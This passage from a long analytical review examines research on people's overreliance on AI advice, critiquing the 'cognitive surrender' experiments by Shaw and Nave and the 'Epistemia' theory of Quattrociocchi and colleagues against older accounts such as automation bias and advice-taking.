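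In an experiment that Sun reports, the AI's level of certainty affected people's confidence in their decisions more than the correctness of its advice did. The effect size (partial eta squared) was 0.12 for certainty and 0.03 for correctness. This seems to be even stronger evidence that wording matters, but both effects were small in practice. Average confidence differed by less than 0.4 points on a seven-point scale between high and low certainty. People's confidence in a decision also doesn't show whether they followed the AI.

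Poelitz and colleagues cite research by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that people's acceptance of a model's advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the confidence the model stated. Chatbot users may seldom be able to judge accuracy this way, since many never learn which answers were wrong.

The user's knowledge can matter more than any of these changes in wording. In the breast-imaging simulation, junior and advanced residents who received wrong advice differed by 44 points. Comparing this gap with the effects of wording is rough, because the experiments used different tasks and the advanced residents may have had other advantages. A single experiment could give a better comparison by testing participants' knowledge first and then varying the wording. If fluent text causes overreliance because people judge by fluency when they lack knowledge, its effect should be largest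 among those who know least about the subject.

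## Cognitive surrender: the claim and the experiments

Fluent wording is one possible reason people accept a chatbot's errors. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who study decision-making at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, propose another in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They argue that people with an AI at hand may stop reasoning and adopt its answer as their own, which they call cognitive surrender. In their view, older ideas such as automation bias cannot fully explain it.

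### A third system outside the brain

Their theory extends a model that Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in which System 1 is fast and intuitive and System 2 is slow and deliberate. Nave gave examples of both in an April conference call, published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026). Most people know at once what two plus two is, but have to work out 1,347 times 12. They tend to avoid that effort unless they doubt their first answer or have a good reason to get it right.

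Shaw and Nave add a System 3, which is reasoning done by an AI outside the brain, and call the model Tri-System Theory. (Other researchers had already proposed a "System 0" for AI.) An AI's answer takes as little effort as an intuition but looks like careful analysis, so people feel less need to deliberate.

The theory distinguishes surrender from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but stays in charge of the reasoning. Someone who uses a calculator for the multiplication in a household budget is offloading. In surrender, the person glances at the problem, asks the AI and accepts its answer without checking it. Shaw and Nave also describe an "autopilot" route, in which the person asks the AI without even glancing at the problem. They regard automation bias as specific errors and surrender as a broader disposition to depend on AI.

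The line between offloading and surrender is hard to draw. The paper gives navigating by GPS as an example of offloading, but its introduction lists following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets among the habits that reflect surrender. On the call, Nave compared surrender to following GPS directions into a lake. If the same tool allows both, the difference must lie in how the person uses it. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) quotes Nave as saying that people who surrender don't recognise that they have handed over the decision. The experiments did not test this, and someone who copies a number from a chat window probably knows where it came from.

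### One puzzle as a participant meets it

All three experiments used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Many people think of 10 cents. But the bat would then cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, then

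*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so *x* = 0.05.

Shaw and Nave reworded the puzzles because many people know the originals. Participants typed their answers into a box and could ask ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, anything they liked without leaving the survey. If they asked about the puzzle in front of them, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the bat-and-ball example, it would answer either 5 cents, which is right, or 10 cents.

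Participants can detect the wrong answer by doing one addition. The puzzles therefore meet Jovchevski and colleagues' condition for automation bias, which is that evidence against the tool must be available to the user.

### The three experiments

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, of whom 238 could consult the AI and 121 could not. Participants with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

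People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to AI solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The last two figures include puzzles on which people didn't consult the AI. People with access to AI were also more confident in their answers, at 77.0 on a 100-point scale compared with 65.3 for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong AI answers rose.

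In the second experiment, 228 of 485 people had a 30-second limit on each puzzle. Everyone had access to the AI on six puzzles and worked without it on one for comparison. Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance on the AI, but those with the limit consulted it slightly less often (49.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for those without), possibly because asking a chatbot also takes time.

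Right answers from the AI did help people under time pressure. Those who used it at least twice were 71.3% accurate when the AI was right and 12.1% accurate when it was wrong. The whole time-pressure group, including people who used the AI less, averaged 32.6% on the puzzle they did alone. The comparison is imperfect because people chose whether to use the AI, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

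The third experiment tested rewards and feedback on 450 people online. Of these, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. After consulting the AI, they rejected its wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without rewards or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). Participants were again more confident with AI access, and about equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong.

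| Condition | Solved without AI | Solved with AI available | Wrong advice followed after consulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | about 51% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% | 72.3% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | 57.7% |

In four of the five conditions, people scored about five to seven points higher with the AI available, even though it was wrong about half the time. They did worse than they would have without AI only on the puzzles it got wrong. On the call, however, Nave said the key finding was that people end up worse off with AI than without it.

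### How many of the errors came from the AI

The AI's wrong answers were the ones that many people reach unaided. A participant who had already thought of 10 cents and then saw the AI give the same answer would count as surrendering. Shaw and Nave did not record participants' answers before they saw the AI's, so they can't separate these people from those the AI misled.

The first experiment does allow an estimate. When the AI was wrong, access to it lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If it affected only the puzzles on which people asked, the loss on those was

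14.3 ÷ 0.528 = 27 points.

People followed the AI about 80 out of every 100 times they consulted it when it was wrong. They would otherwise have been right in roughly 27 of those 80 cases, and would probably have been wrong anyway in the other 53. Shaw says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, an interview with both researchers, that people adopted wrong answers over 80% of the time. The rate was 79.8% in the first experiment and 73.2% across all three. Both figures are much higher than the rate at which the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one.

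The choice of wrong answers also limits what the experiments can show about intuition. Surrender is supposed to override both intuition and deliberation, but someone who accepts 10 cents is following their intuition. A more telling test would have the AI answer 8 cents, which hardly anyone would think of. If people accepted that just as often, it would be much clearer that they were replacing their own answer with the AI's.

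Shaw and Nave also tried to measure surrender and offloading separately. They looked at all the cases in which people consulted an AI that was wrong:

- In 73.2%, people gave the AI's wrong answer, which the researchers counted as surrender.
- In 19.7%, people rejected it and answered correctly, which they counted as offloading.
- In 7.1%, people rejected it but still answered incorrectly.

These categories fit the theory poorly. A participant who studied the AI's explanation and found it convincing counts as surrendering, even though they thought about it. Participants who ignored the AI and solved the puzzle alone count as offloading without delegating any of the work. When the AI was right, the method cannot distinguish surrender from offloading, because both lead to the same answer. The theory also predicts that people who surrender will give shorter justifications, but the experiments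 could not test this because participants gave only their answers.

Under time pressure, the share counted as offloading fell by about 12 points to 6.2%. The share who rejected the AI but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points, so most of the fall in offloading was not a move to surrender. These people apparently didn't have time to find the right answer.

### What older explanations predict

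Miscalibrated trust, the effort of checking and ordinary advice-taking all apply to these experiments. In ordinary advice-taking, people combine advice with their own view according to how good they think the adviser is. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) point out in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* that people usually give advice from others too little weight, and move only about a third of the way toward it.

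An 80% rate of following wrong advice seems far higher than that, but the two figures are hard to compare. A person can't move a third of the way from 5 cents to 10 cents if they believe one of the answers must be right. Participants also chose when to ask for advice, and people probably ask most often when they have little confidence in their own answer.

| Result | Tri-System Theory | Miscalibrated trust | Cost of checking | Ordinary advice-taking |
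|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises and falls with the AI's | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted |
| Confidence rises with AI access | Predicted | Predicted | No clear prediction | Predicted if people think the adviser is good |
| Time pressure does not increase consultation | Opposite predicted | Predicted | Opposite predicted, unless asking takes too long | No clear prediction |
| Rewards and feedback make people reject more wrong advice | Predicted | Predicted, because of the feedback | Predicted, because of the rewards | Predicted, because of the feedback |
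| People who trust AI more follow more wrong advice | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted, because they see less need to check | Predicted |
| People who score higher on a reasoning test follow less wrong advice | Predicted | No clear prediction | Predicted, because checking is easier for them | Predicted, because their own answers are better |

Each of these results could be predicted without Tri-System Theory. The rise in confidence comes closest to being a prediction unique to the theory, because Shaw and Nave argue that AI suppresses the doubts that would normally make people think again. But some of the rise was justified, because AI access in the first experiment raised average accuracy by about 5.5 points while raising confidence by 11.7. The AI's wrong answers also matched many people's first thought, and people feel surer when a second source agrees with them.

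Each one-standard-deviation increase in trust in AI was associated with about 4.4 times the odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it. But participants rated their trust after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the AI.

### Surrender or reasonable delegation

Participants had reason to expect good advice. Shaw and Nave describe AI as highly accurate on structured tasks, and nobody told participants that this one would be wrong half the time. Someone who expects to solve fewer than half the puzzles alone, and believes the AI solves nearly all of them, can reasonably use its answers.

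Shaw and Nave address this objection with the third experiment. They argue that if people defer because they think the AI is accurate, telling them after each puzzle whether they were right should make them defer less. With this feedback, people rejected wrong advice twice as often, though the researchers emphasise that most still followed it.

A few errors should not destroy a well-founded belief in the AI, though. Suppose someone starts out believing that the AI is right 90% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen it get nine answers right out of ten. They then consult it on four puzzles and learn that it was right on two. Their new estimate is

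(9 + 2) ÷ (10 + 4) = 79%.

That is still higher than the 64.2% that people with rewards and feedback scored on their own. If the only choices were following the AI and working alone, this person should keep following it. They could do better by checking its answers, which takes only a few seconds on a puzzle like the bat and ball. Skipping that check may well be a mistake, but older accounts of complacency and mental shortcuts already describe it.

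Rewards and feedback also reduced the AI's influence less than the rejection rates suggest. Without them, people solved 68.5% of puzzles when the AI was right and 30.7% when it was wrong, a gap of 37.8 points. With them, people solved 81.0% and 45.5%, a gap of 35.5 points. People got better at the puzzles overall, and some of the extra rejections probably came from people who now knew the right answer. This supports Shaw and Nave's claim that the pattern persists, but weakens their claim that rewards and feedback reduce surrender.

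For Shaw and Nave, people surrender when control passes to the AI, whether or not the outcome is good. Their paper states that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best thing to do, and on the Capitol Forum call, Nave said that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". But the experiments recorded answers and confidence, which do not show whether control had passed to the AI. The data therefore do not separate surrender from reasonable delegation to a tool that people believed to be accurate.

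On the same call, Nave named two signs of surrender: people do worse than they would have without the AI, and they are more confident. People would show both signs with any trusted adviser if an experimenter secretly made the advice wrong. A doctor's mistaken diagnosis also leaves a patient who believes it worse off and more certain than before.

Shaw explained how offloading can turn into surrender. People let an AI write code, see that it does this well, and begin to rely on it for other things, such as mental health, where it may be much less accurate. This is plausible, but it describes miscalibrated trust, in which people carry a belief about accuracy from one task to another.

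### Critics and related experiments

No other team seems to have published a direct replication as of early December 2026. The closest test, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), recorded people's first answers. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could revise their answers. In some conditions, the AI argued for the right answer in every early conversation, and in others it argued for the wrong one.

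When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed the AI 67% of the time if it had been reliable and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a bad record did not make the AI less persuasive. People tended to rely on the AI from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of its errors. The trust account predicts these results. They also suggest that feedback alone may explain much of the change in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which combined feedback with rewards. Money can also affect reliance. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments with film questions, people asked the AI for help less often when they earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

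Jones and colleagues also compared AI advisers with human ones, which Shaw and Nave's experiments did not do. Participants followed the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human ones 65%. The host of the conference call had asked whether people surrender to other people in the same way. Nave answered that AI is easier to use and always available, and Shaw said that it covers far more subjects. None of these advantages applied in Jones and colleagues' experiment, because both kinds of adviser were available for the same questions. The AI may have argued better than the human advisers, who were other participants. But participants still followed the humans most of the time, so much of the deference does not depend on the adviser being an AI.

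Advice can also fail to change decisions people care about. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), most of the 572 participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, while the rest served as advisers. Some of those deciding first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a human adviser and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI nor the human advisers changed how they split the money. This is only a mild challenge to Tri-System Theory, since a choice about giving has no correct answer for an AI to supply. It does show that people don't always give up their own judgement when an AI is available.

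Marcoccia and colleagues make two criticisms of research like Shaw and Nave's. One is that following AI advice is usually rational, so a drop in independent thinking may be a sensible division of labour rather than a harm. The other is that Shaw and Nave measured only whether people answered correctly, not whether they would have preferred to say "I don't know". Someone who types in the AI's answer because they have no idea how to solve a puzzle has not given up any judgement of their own.

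Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, point out that the puzzles in the Cognitive Reflection Test are maths problems, and question whether they measure anything that ordinary maths problems don't. If they don't, a person who answers 10 cents may have thought hard and made a mistake, and a person who asks the AI may be looking for help with maths they can't do. The experiments would still count both as failures to deliberate.

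Some researchers have adopted the term without testing it against alternatives. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students who used AI for maths problems, describes its results as surrender "operating at population scale". The study links generative AI to less time spent on problems and less knowledge gained, and reports that these links depended on supervision. Students who skip the work when nobody is watching may just be saving effort, as the cost account predicts. They would learn less whether they handed over their exercises thoughtlessly or on purpose.

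Nave also wrote *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (2026) with Meincke and Terwiesch. It is about trust in ethical advice, so it is not a replication of the reasoning experiments.

### A result that would count against the theory

An experimenter could repeat the first experiment with a third group, who would have a button that opens an answer key written by a maths teacher instead of a chatbot. The key would give the same answers and explanations as the AI, just as quickly, and the experimenter would tell both groups the same thing about how often their source was right. If wrong answers from the key lowered accuracy and raised confidence as much as wrong answers from the AI, that would count against Tri-System Theory. The effect would then come from having an easy, trusted answer at hand, whether or not an AI supplied it.

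Shaw and Nave could reply that a chatbot will answer almost any question, while an answer key covers only a few. That difference may well affect the habits people form over months of use, but it could not explain a result from a single session with seven puzzles, because an answer key would cover all seven.

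## Epistemia: the claim and the experiments

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi and several co-authors use "epistemia" to mean a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluating a claim. They hold that it differs in kind from automation bias, because a language model has no beliefs and so cannot know anything. The arguments for that difference are weak, but some of the same researchers have run five experiments in which people with access to an AI almost stopped saying "I don't know".

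### A term from a study of news sites

The word "epistemia" comes from research on how language models judge news outlets. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the home pages of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. They compared the answers with those of NewsGuard, a service that rates news sites against fixed editorial standards. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on the reliable sites, and two of the six wrongly rejected about a third of them.

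Loru and colleagues doubted that the models had evaluated the pages' content, partly because the models did almost as well with only the web address. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, one Gemini model scored 0.86 with the home page and 0.78 without it, and a GPT model scored 0.79 and 0.77. The models may have been repeating associations from their training text. The researchers called the danger epistemia, "the illusion of knowledge emerging when surface plausibility replaces verification". But recalling an outlet's reputation is not always superficial, since an experienced journalist who recognises the name does the same.

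The researchers also asked 50 people in Rome to judge Italian news outlets. Each person chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the home page and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. AI agents followed the same steps, and the comparison covered 27 outlets. The people were about equally likely to call an outlet reliable whether NewsGuard rated it reliable or unreliable. The agents rejected every outlet NewsGuard rated unreliable, but also many it rated reliable. Both groups put factual accuracy first. After that, the people gave more weight to writing style and emotive language, and the agents gave more to whether a site discloses its owners, which professional fact-checkers also look for.

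This result is awkward for a theory about surface plausibility, because the people relied more on surface features than the models did. The study also contains no evidence about overreliance, since none of the 50 people saw a model's verdict. It compares how people and models judge news sites, and the idea that users would mistake one kind of judgment for the other was a conjecture.

### The definition and the seven fault lines

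Two months later, Quattrociocchi and colleagues developed the term into a theory. They define Epistemia as the "structural condition in which linguistic plausibility substitutes for epistemic evaluation". Epistemic evaluation here means working out whether a claim is true and well supported. The user feels that they know something without having done that work.

They describe a model's writing as a walk through a network of words, in which each step leads to a likely next word and nothing separates true continuations from false ones. They then compare seven stages of human judgement with seven stages of a model's processing. At each stage they find a "fault line":

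| Fault line | People, in their account | Language models, in their account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from the senses and from other people | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in a situation | Cut text into short pieces |
| Experience | Use memories, concepts and intuitions about objects and minds | Use statistical links between words |
| Motivation | Have feelings and goals | Have none of their own |
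| Causality | Reason about causes and about what might have happened | Rely on what tends to occur together |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can hold back | Cannot notice it and must answer |
| Value | Have something to lose by being wrong | Have nothing to lose |

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that Epistemia is not reducible to automation bias, although automation bias can make it worse. They add that Epistemia does not depend on how often the system is wrong.

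### Whether automation bias requires a machine with beliefs

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that automation bias presupposes that the tool is "at least in principle, an epistemic agent". They mean something that forms and revises beliefs, and so can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. They argue that a language model is not an epistemic agent, so its users must have a different problem.

The history of the term counts against this. The cockpit computer that falsely reported an engine fire had no beliefs, and neither did the panel that misled students in the 1999 flight simulation. The definition by Mosier and colleagues requires only a person and an automated cue, which can be a warning light. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* centres its explanation on the user's attention, which can lapse with any kind of tool.

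The argument also conflates two kinds of trust. Trusting a friend to be honest requires a friend with beliefs and intentions, while trusting a thermometer to be accurate requires only that it usually reads correctly. Automation bias has always concerned trust in accuracy. For example, a nurse trusts a thermometer too much by relying on it when it reads two degrees low and the patient obviously has a fever.

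### Whether error rates matter

Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that Epistemia persists even when a system is accurate, because the harm lies in bypassing evaluation. If this is read as a prediction about behaviour, people should check equally little however accurate the system is. An experiment by Jones and colleagues contradicts that prediction, because participants who learned the correct answers later followed a reliable AI about three times as often as one that had always been wrong.

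The claim makes more sense as a view about what is harmful. It then resembles the argument of Jovchevski and colleagues that a radiologist who defers against their own judgement does something wrong even if the patient is healthy. But it covers far more cases. A passenger who reads a departure time from a printed timetable accepts it without evaluating it, and few people would call that a harm. The natural reply is that railway staff worked out and checked the timetable. In that case, the harm depends on whether anyone has evaluated the information, and a user who doesn't evaluate it may be doing nothing wrong.

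Complacency also covers unchecked use that happens to turn out well, but whether a user is complacent depends on how much they check relative to the tool's known failure rate. Epistemia has no such standard, so it doesn't define how much checking is enough.

### Whether a model must always answer

In describing the metacognitive fault line, Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that language models "must always produce an output", which makes invented answers unavoidable. This is true in the narrow sense that a model responds to a prompt with some text, but that text can be "I don't know". They reply that such phrases do not reflect any internal signal of confidence.

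That reply is too strong. Steyvers and colleagues found that models usually assigned a higher probability to a right answer than to a wrong one, so a model can contain some information about its likely errors. But that information is unreliable, and in the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues it predicted errors no better than chance.

A supplement to the later film experiments contains a good example of a model declining to guess. In July 2026 Marcoccia and colleagues asked three commercial chatbots which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied that the figurehead changes from book to book and offered to look it up if the user named a particular album or film. When asked what vehicle a character called Monica drives in an Italian comedy, it retrieved and cited an online database of cars in films but still named the wrong Toyota.

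Some systems also test their own output. A model can write a mathematical proof in a formal language and send it to a proof checker, a separate program that accepts the proof only if every step is valid. If the checker rejects the proof, the system as a whole can withdraw it and try again, even if the language model inside it has no beliefs. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

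Quattrociocchi and colleagues call retrieval, tools and external memory "partial mitigations" and warn that they could worsen Epistemia by making answers more persuasive. The worry is reasonable for citations, because links can raise trust even when the sources barely support the answer. It is much less convincing for a proof checker, because a proof that passes deserves the extra confidence. The fault line describes a language model working alone better than it describes many of the systems people used in 2026.

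### The same text from a person and a model

Suppose a tenant receives a paragraph about notice periods, and either a solicitor or a chatbot could have written those exact words. The tenant cannot tell from the text which of them did, so they cannot respond to the difference. Such cases are realistic. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports that people in a short conversation cannot tell current models from a real person.

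A model's architecture can still affect readers indirectly, through the text itself, through their beliefs about who wrote it and, over months of use, through the mistakes they learn to expect. An experimenter can vary the wording, the authorship label or the track record. If all three stay the same, the architecture cannot affect the reader.

Whether this is an objection depends on the version of the theory. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Epistemia is a product of the technology's design, "not a psychological quirk". A few months later, in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Quattrociocchi called it "a flaw in people's interpretation of these models". A flaw in interpretation looks a lot like automation bias, and experiments on readers can test it, but they cannot test a condition that exists regardless of how readers behave.

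### The reply about warrant

Defenders of the theory can answer that it has always been mainly about warrant, the grounds that make a claim worth believing, rather than behaviour. The Scientific American essay describes an imaginary doctor who has never touched a body and has learned only how diagnoses usually sound. A patient might accept this doctor's diagnosis as readily as anyone else's, even though it isn't based on an examination, as an ordinary doctor's would be. An experiment that measured only what patients do would not detect that the examination was missing.

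The reply also applies to the wider supply of information. Quattrociocchi and colleagues fear a world in which fluent text is easier to obtain than justified belief. If reference sites and news reports consisted largely of text that nobody had evaluated, a careful reader might compare three of them, find that they agreed, and still learn very little. This could happen even if no individual had relied on AI too much.

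This is the best case for the theory, and it is a serious concern. But it calls for different evidence. Researchers would have to trace claims in circulation to their origins and find out how many anyone had checked, which none of the experiments described here did. A model's lack of beliefs also doesn't settle whether its output has warrant. A thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever because people have tested thermometers, and people can likewise test a model's answers to a particular kind of question.

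### An unequal comparison

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but object to the comparison behind it. The seven-stage comparison includes the human's body, history, colleagues and institutions that correct mistakes, but only the model's internal mechanism, so part of the gap between them comes from how the comparison was set up.

They add that the comparison is too generous to people, who also confuse correlation with cause, misjudge their own confidence and make judgments when the evidence is thin. Science is reliable largely because written records, repeated experiments and critical reviewers make up for these failings. The verdicts of the 50 people in Rome support the point, because they had little relation to NewsGuard's.

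Cabitza and Colombo's main example is a clinician who uses the same language model in two ways. In the first, the clinician asks a general-purpose chatbot. In the second, the system retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, and shows where sources conflict, and the clinician must verify and sign each statement before it enters the patient's record. The model works the same way internally in both cases, but the resulting claims have very different support. They conclude that the status of a claim depends on the whole practice around it.

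The example answers the argument that a model's architecture decides the matter, but it doesn't show that the second arrangement works. Clinicians might sign statements without reading them, which is what Mitchell and colleagues fear people supervising AI agents will do. An experimenter could test the second arrangement by planting the same errors in both systems and counting how many from each reach the record.

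Cabitza and Colombo also propose a broader label, "epistemic schizologia", for a split between text that has the form of knowledge and the practices of checking, criticism and responsibility that would support it. They offer no test of this idea. Their practical advice is close to that of Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who also recommend human review, visible sources and clear responsibility.

### Six questions about films

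The experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro test whether people still decline to answer when they don't know, which is a narrower and more measurable question. The researchers call declining to answer "judgment suspension". It is a useful addition to the usual measures of reliance, most of which count only right and wrong answers.

Across five experiments, researchers asked 3,132 people the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants typed their answers and could always decline. The researchers counted blanks, random typing and phrases such as "I don't know" as declining, but counted a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

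The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. Marcoccia and colleagues chose such questions deliberately, because if the AI were usually right, fewer "I don't know" answers could simply mean that people were making good use of a reliable source.

The experiments differed as follows:

- Study 1a let half the participants put each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests.
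- Study 1b replaced the live model with recorded answers, three for each question, and showed one at random to anyone who asked.
- Study 2 added money for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. It also asked everyone how confident they were.
- Study 3 dropped the confidence question, which might have encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the payments at every question.
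- Study 4 displayed the AI's answer automatically.

| Study | People | Payments | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 | 812 in all | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 in all | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
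| 4 | 853 in all | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The drop in declining is large and appears in every comparison. It does not depend on people choosing to consult the AI, because it was just as large in Study 4.

Across the last three studies, participants who received no payments were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. In Study 2, participants' confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People who decline to answer presumably report little confidence, which lowers the average without AI. But even if everyone who declined had reported zero, the average for the remaining answers would be only about 36.

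#### Ignorance replaced and knowledge replaced

These averages combine a fall in unanswered questions with a fall in right answers. In the last three studies, participants without AI or payments left about 28 of every 100 questions unanswered, got 27 or 28 right and got 44 or 45 wrong. Participants with AI left one unanswered, got nine right and got about 90 wrong. Of the roughly 45 additional wrong answers, about 27 correspond to the fall in unanswered questions and 18 to the fall in right answers.

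The 18 are the stronger evidence of overreliance. Someone who remembers a red and white uniform and then types "yellow" because the AI gave that colour has ignored their own memory. The other 27 are harder to interpret, since a person with no memory of the film had nothing to compare the AI's answer with unless they looked it up.

Most people seem to have copied the AI. Of its 18 recorded answers, one was right by the researchers' key (a green turtle) and another was partly right (a white uniform with blue trim). Someone who copied every answer would therefore score about 6%, or 11% if the partly right one counted. Participants without payments scored 7% to 11%. The marking was also generous enough to accept "a car" for Monica's vehicle, so someone who shortened the AI's wrong answer, "Fiat 500", to "a car" would have gained a point.

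#### The effect of payments

Before Studies 2 to 4, Marcoccia and colleagues registered a prediction that payments would make people decline more often, but that this effect would be smaller when AI was available. The data did not support this interaction in any of the three studies (*p* = 0.312, 0.506 and 0.784). The researchers conclude that AI and payments acted largely independently.

That conclusion depends on measuring the change in percentage points. In Study 3, payments raised the rate of declining by 9 points without AI (from 31.7% to 40.7%) and by a similar 6 points with it (from 1.7% to 7.8%). But the rate with AI more than quadrupled. Measured by odds, payments had a larger effect with AI than without it in Studies 3 and 4, the opposite of the prediction.

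Payments also raised accuracy among people who had AI and made them ask it less often. In Study 3, they asked it about an average of 4.5 questions out of six instead of 5.3. The main reason is probably that people trusted their own memories more often when a mistake cost money. Some may also have searched the web, which the researchers did not record, but if that were the main reason, payments should also have helped people without AI, and in Studies 3 and 4 they did not.

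The payments were small, and the threat of losing them may not have been convincing. Someone who got all six questions wrong would lose 60 cents, more than the basic fee of 30 pence.

#### A lower threshold or a better source

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for responding, so that they answer on weaker grounds. They argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the results, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong, so following its advice may still have been reasonable.

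The payments make this easy to work out. If a person thinks an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected gain from giving it is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents,

which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.5. Suppose someone has no idea what Monica drives and gives their best guess a 10% chance. Answering would lose 8 cents on average, so they should decline. Now an AI offers an answer, and they believe it is right 80% of the time on such questions. Answering should gain 6 cents. The person's threshold is 50% in both cases, and only their estimate has changed.

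The confidence ratings fit this explanation. With payments, average confidence was 37.7 without AI, below the break-even point, and 73.5 with AI, well above it. The higher confidence was mistaken. By the averages in the table, people with AI would have lost 36 to 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 to 7 cents for those without it. These losses are still consistent with people applying a sensible rule to false beliefs.

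Participants used to newer chatbots also had some reason to expect good answers about films, and the survey did not name the weaker model it used. When the researchers put the six questions to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each gave five answers that were right by the researchers' key. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave three and declined to choose on another question. All three models failed the question about Monica's vehicle.

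When there were no payments, participants didn't even need to make this calculation, because they lost nothing by answering wrong and the researchers had asked them to answer where possible. Participants with AI could type its answer, but the others had to make one up.

Another experiment could test whether AI lowers people's threshold for answering or strengthens their belief that their answer is right. After showing the advice, researchers would ask people how likely their best answer is to be right, then let them answer or decline. If AI lowers the threshold, people with AI will answer at stated probabilities at which people without it decline. If it only strengthens belief, both groups will answer equally often at the same stated probability. Study 2 can't settle this because participants rated their confidence after responding, and a rating given alongside "I don't know" doesn't show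 how likely they thought their best guess was to be right.

#### Advice from other sources

All five experiments compared AI with no help, so they cannot show that AI suppresses "I don't know" more than other advice would. A note reading "another participant answered Fiat 500" might also have persuaded many people to answer, and in Jones and colleagues' experiment people followed human advisers most of the time.

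Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a search engine would be less risky because it might turn up conflicting sources, but they did not include a search group. They also cite earlier research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things, so some of the rise in confidence might occur with search too. An experimenter could test this by presenting the same wrong answers as coming from an AI, a stranger or a search engine.

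The researchers acknowledge that they used only one kind of question and did not test whether people decline to answer as rarely when the AI is usually right. They also leave the cause open: people may trust the AI, an available answer may make committing seem less risky, or fluent text may suppress the doubt that would otherwise make someone pause. Only the last explanation is close to Epistemia, and the experiments did not vary how fluent the answers were.

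## Deciding whether a new label adds a testable prediction

Cognitive surrender and Epistemia are not the only new names for relying too much on AI. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, warn that effortless interfaces lead people to stop thinking. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, describe "autonomy surrender", a gradual loss of the ability to decide without help. A new name may draw attention to a problem, but it adds to psychology only if it leads researchers to expect a result that older accounts do not. Five steps can check this:

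1. Restate the claim without the label.
2. List what older accounts already predict.
3. Find a result on which the claim and the older accounts differ.
4. Check that the label's measure is distinct from existing measures.
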